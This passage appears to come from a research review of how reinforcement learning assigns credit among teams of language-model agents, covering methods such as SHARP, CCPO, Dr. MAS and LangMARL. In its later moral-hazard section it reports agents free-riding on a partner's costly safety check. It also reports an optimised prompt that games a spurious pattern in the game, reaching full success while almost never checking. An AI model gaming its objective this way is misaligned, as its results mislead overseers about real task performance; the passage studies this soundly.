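With only a shared score, two agents trained together did worse than one agent trained alone. On the four benchmarks used to test each change separately, the full method averaged 50.0%. The average fell to 45.0% with the division by turns restored, 43.6% without the influence bonus and 47.2% without restarts. Some of these benchmarks are small, and a drop from 20% to 13.3% on one competition set is probably a difference of two questions out of 30.

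The laziness therefore came partly from a flaw in the learner, which the researchers could correct without changing the reward. But the influence bonus is a new hand-designed reward, and it can favor misleading turns, since these can influence the next turn as much as helpful ones can.

### Taking one agent out

Difference rewards depend on what the team would have earned without a given agent. In a team of language models, a program can determine this by hiding that agent's contribution and having the rest of the team answer again.

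*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner hands out subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. A worker's credit is the team's score minus its score with that worker's contribution hidden. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. Each agent then trains on

0.9 × team score + 0.9 × own credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls.

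The method is named after Shapley values, but it removes only one worker at a time, as a difference reward does. Two workers that find the same fact therefore both get zero credit.

SHARP averaged 32.56 over four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained on a shared reward. Most of the gain came from the benchmark used for training, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. On another benchmark, it rose only from 37.10 to 37.29.

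Even after training with SHARP, only 13.0% of the workers' contributions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The other 83%, approximately, did not change the score. Exact credit is therefore usually zero, as in the all-or-nothing game.

Errors in the score also lead to errors in the credit. One logged question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. With a search worker's help, the team correctly answered that no formal parties existed yet. Without that help, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The study classes the worker as harmful, evidently because the benchmark counts the second answer as correct.

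SHARP needs one extra evaluation per worker in every attempt, so the extra computation grows linearly with the size of the team. In the experiments, the time per training batch rose from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the evaluations can run in parallel. The trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea, CCPO, with two agents. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result when it answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward combines the team's result with the result it gets when answering alone.

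On MATH500, CCPO with GRPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. On other benchmarks, it did better in nine comparisons and worse in five. On a set of competition problems, one model scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. With a different training algorithm, another model also did worse with CCPO on MATH500, scoring 84.4% compared with 87.0%. These are single training runs, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

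CCPO would need a lot of extra computation in a long chain of agents. Removing one agent means running every later agent again, so doing this for each agent in a chain of n takes n(n − 1)/2 extra turns if each agent normally acts once. That is one extra turn for two agents and 45 for ten.

### One average for different agents

GRPO can also become unstable when agents have different jobs. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three agents to answer questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The search agent takes part in only some attempts, but ordinary GRPO compares its results with the average over all attempts.

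Suppose six of eight attempts succeed without a search. The other two use the search agent once each, and one succeeds. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the search agent's normalised score is 0.38 for its success and −2.65 for its failure. The squares of these two scores average 3.6, whereas the squares of normalised scores should average 1. Scores this large can cause sudden, oversized updates.

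For each agent, Feng and colleagues instead use the mean and standard deviation of the attempts it took part in. The search agent then receives 1 and −1. These scores no longer reflect that attempts without a search did better, so the verifier, which takes part in every attempt, has to learn when a search is worthwhile.

The correction mattered most when each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary GRPO, the team learned to stop calling the search agent and scored 28.0. With separate averages, it scored 43.8, slightly above the 42.1 of a single trained agent. When the agents shared one model, the team scored 41.5 with ordinary GRPO and 42.5 with separate averages. The researchers report a 15.2% relative improvement on search tasks over four settings, but it would be about 5% without the run that scored 28.0.

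This is only indirect evidence about changing partners. The diagnosed cause is a mismatch between the agents' average scores, which could occur even if their policies did not change. Learning can make the mismatch worse, because separate models diverge and change how often they call on each other. Freezing every agent except one would show how much of the instability comes from partners that are still learning. CCPO's theoretical guarantee of steady improvement also applies to updating one agent while the others stay fixed.

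### Choosing how many agents to create

Some teams have no fixed size because an "orchestrator" creates agents as it works. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys such systems. The company Moonshot reports that it trained its Kimi K2.5 system to create up to 100 agents. The orchestrator must decide when to create an agent, what to delegate to whom, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. None of the 84 works and systems Zhang had collected by May 2026 used reinforcement learning explicitly to train the decision to stop.

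Letting the orchestrator choose the team size adds relatively little to the number of combinations. With five possible jobs per agent, an orchestrator that can create any number of agents up to ten has only 25% more possible joint assignments than one that always creates ten.

It is harder to learn whether a new agent was worth creating. Suppose an orchestrator adds a checker whenever a question looks difficult. Attempts with a checker may then fail more often than attempts without one, even if the checker always helps. As Zhang points out, ordinary training runs can't separate the checker's effect from the question's difficulty unless the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice in the same situation, or the designer adds further assumptions. One solution is to return to the decision and run the task with and without the checker, which again takes more computation.

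### Credit and policies written in words

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replacing numerical feedback with language. Each agent's policy is a set of written instructions. After several episodes, a central model reads the full record of each episode and describes how each agent helped or hurt the team. Further model calls turn these comments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions and rewrite the instructions, without changing the models' weights.

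The researchers tested LangMARL with GPT-4o-mini in Overcooked, where the team's reward came only from delivered soups, and in Pistonball. The table compares it with fixed prompts for step-by-step reasoning and with the best of the other methods tested in each task.

| Task | Fixed prompts | Best other method | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 | 148.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 163.8 | 184.4 |
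| Cramped Room | 126.7 | 151.1 | 171.4 |
| 10 pistons | −0.9 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| 20 pistons | −11.5 | 14.3 | 22.9 |

The agents did worse in both games when they all learned from shared feedback instead of individual comments, so credit assignment still mattered when the feedback was in words. The comparison doesn't include conventional reinforcement learning. The cooks also had hand-designed help in the form of a menu of tasks, such as fetching an ingredient, while a program handled the details of movement.

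A record of what a team did cannot always show whether one agent's actions helped, as Zhang proves in the credit-assignment survey. Suppose a team always succeeds, and one agent posts a warning in half of the episodes. If those episodes would have failed without the warning, the warnings help on average. If the other episodes would have failed with one, because it would have distracted the team, the warnings do harm on average. The record would be the same either way. A language model can guess which explanation is more plausible, but it needs other evidence, such as a rerun, to find out.

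### When the effort helps only a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested what agents do when useful work requires a sacrifice and mainly benefits someone else. Two agents must each choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which, by taking a penalty k and giving up a simple task worth 0.35 points. The partner can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 points for choosing correctly and another 0.5 if both agents do.

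If both agents check, each earns 0.65 − k. If neither does, each can earn 0.35 from the simple task. But an agent that skips the check while its partner does one can earn 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents earn more if both check than if neither does, but each could gain by leaving the check to the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol checked 98.9% of the time when the cost of checking was 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. At 0.40, two agents earn less if both check than if neither does, so the low rate there isn't free-riding. At 0.30, Sol cooperated more than self-interest would predict.

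A second experiment isolated the effect of the incentive by pairing the agent with a scripted partner and varying the agent's share of the team reward. Sol never checked when checking would lose it 0.05 points overall, and always checked when it would gain 0.05, although checking was worthwhile for the team in both cases. Another model, Fable 5, checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking lost it points. Both models understood the payoffs. The way a designer divides the reward can therefore still determine whether an agent does useful work, depending on the model.

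Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the models' prompts, judging them by the game score. The success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Its new prompts relied on a pattern in the game: the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time without the pattern and 100% of the time with it reversed.

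Malenfant's remedy was to train on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, and to credit checking only if it improved the result in every version. The resulting prompts kept the agents checking when the pattern changed. This worked because a person had designed an objective more detailed than success alone.

### Do pretrained agents need less search?

A defender of language objectives could reply that these agents don't start from random behaviour. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸⁰ possible forms, but a language model gives almost all of them a negligible probability. Its training already makes it likely to name the danger in a warning. Two copies of a model may also share conventions that untrained agents would have to learn together.

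The fixed-prompt results from Yao and colleagues give this reply some support. Without training on the task, the cooks scored between 40 and 227 points in five kitchens, whereas cooks who move at random rarely deliver a soup. Agents given the same kind of prompt scored −0.9 in the task with ten pistons and −11.5 with twenty. General knowledge seems to help more with recipes than with moving a ball, though the tasks also differ in team size and in what each agent can see.

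In Malenfant's game, untrained teams succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Agents choosing valid actions at random succeeded 11.7% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did worse. Pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee coordination. But these failures don't all reflect a lack of shared conventions, because some of these models often broke the game's format and others preferred the simple task.

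Shared habits can also hinder coordination. A habit that helps two copies of a model choose the same pot may send both to the left switch when they need to go to different switches, unless their prompts give them different roles. A cleaner test would compare pairs of identical models with pairs of different models, on tasks that require matching choices and tasks that require different ones.

### Which difficulties remain

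Of the three difficulties, credit assignment returns in the most familiar form. A shared score rewards idle agents along with useful ones, and the remedies again compare the team's result with and without a given agent. These remedies usually help, but the gains over a shared reward are often small, and the teams trained in these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

The evidence on changing partners is weaker. Agents with separate models can change how often they use one another, which can make training collapse, but the *Dr. MAS* experiments don't separate this effect from that of badly scaled updates.

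Pretraining narrows the search for good joint actions most when the task resembles what the models already know. The search becomes hard again when success depends on an unfamiliar combination of actions, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, which disappear when every attempt fails. An orchestrator must also learn which agents to create without seeing how other choices would have turned out.
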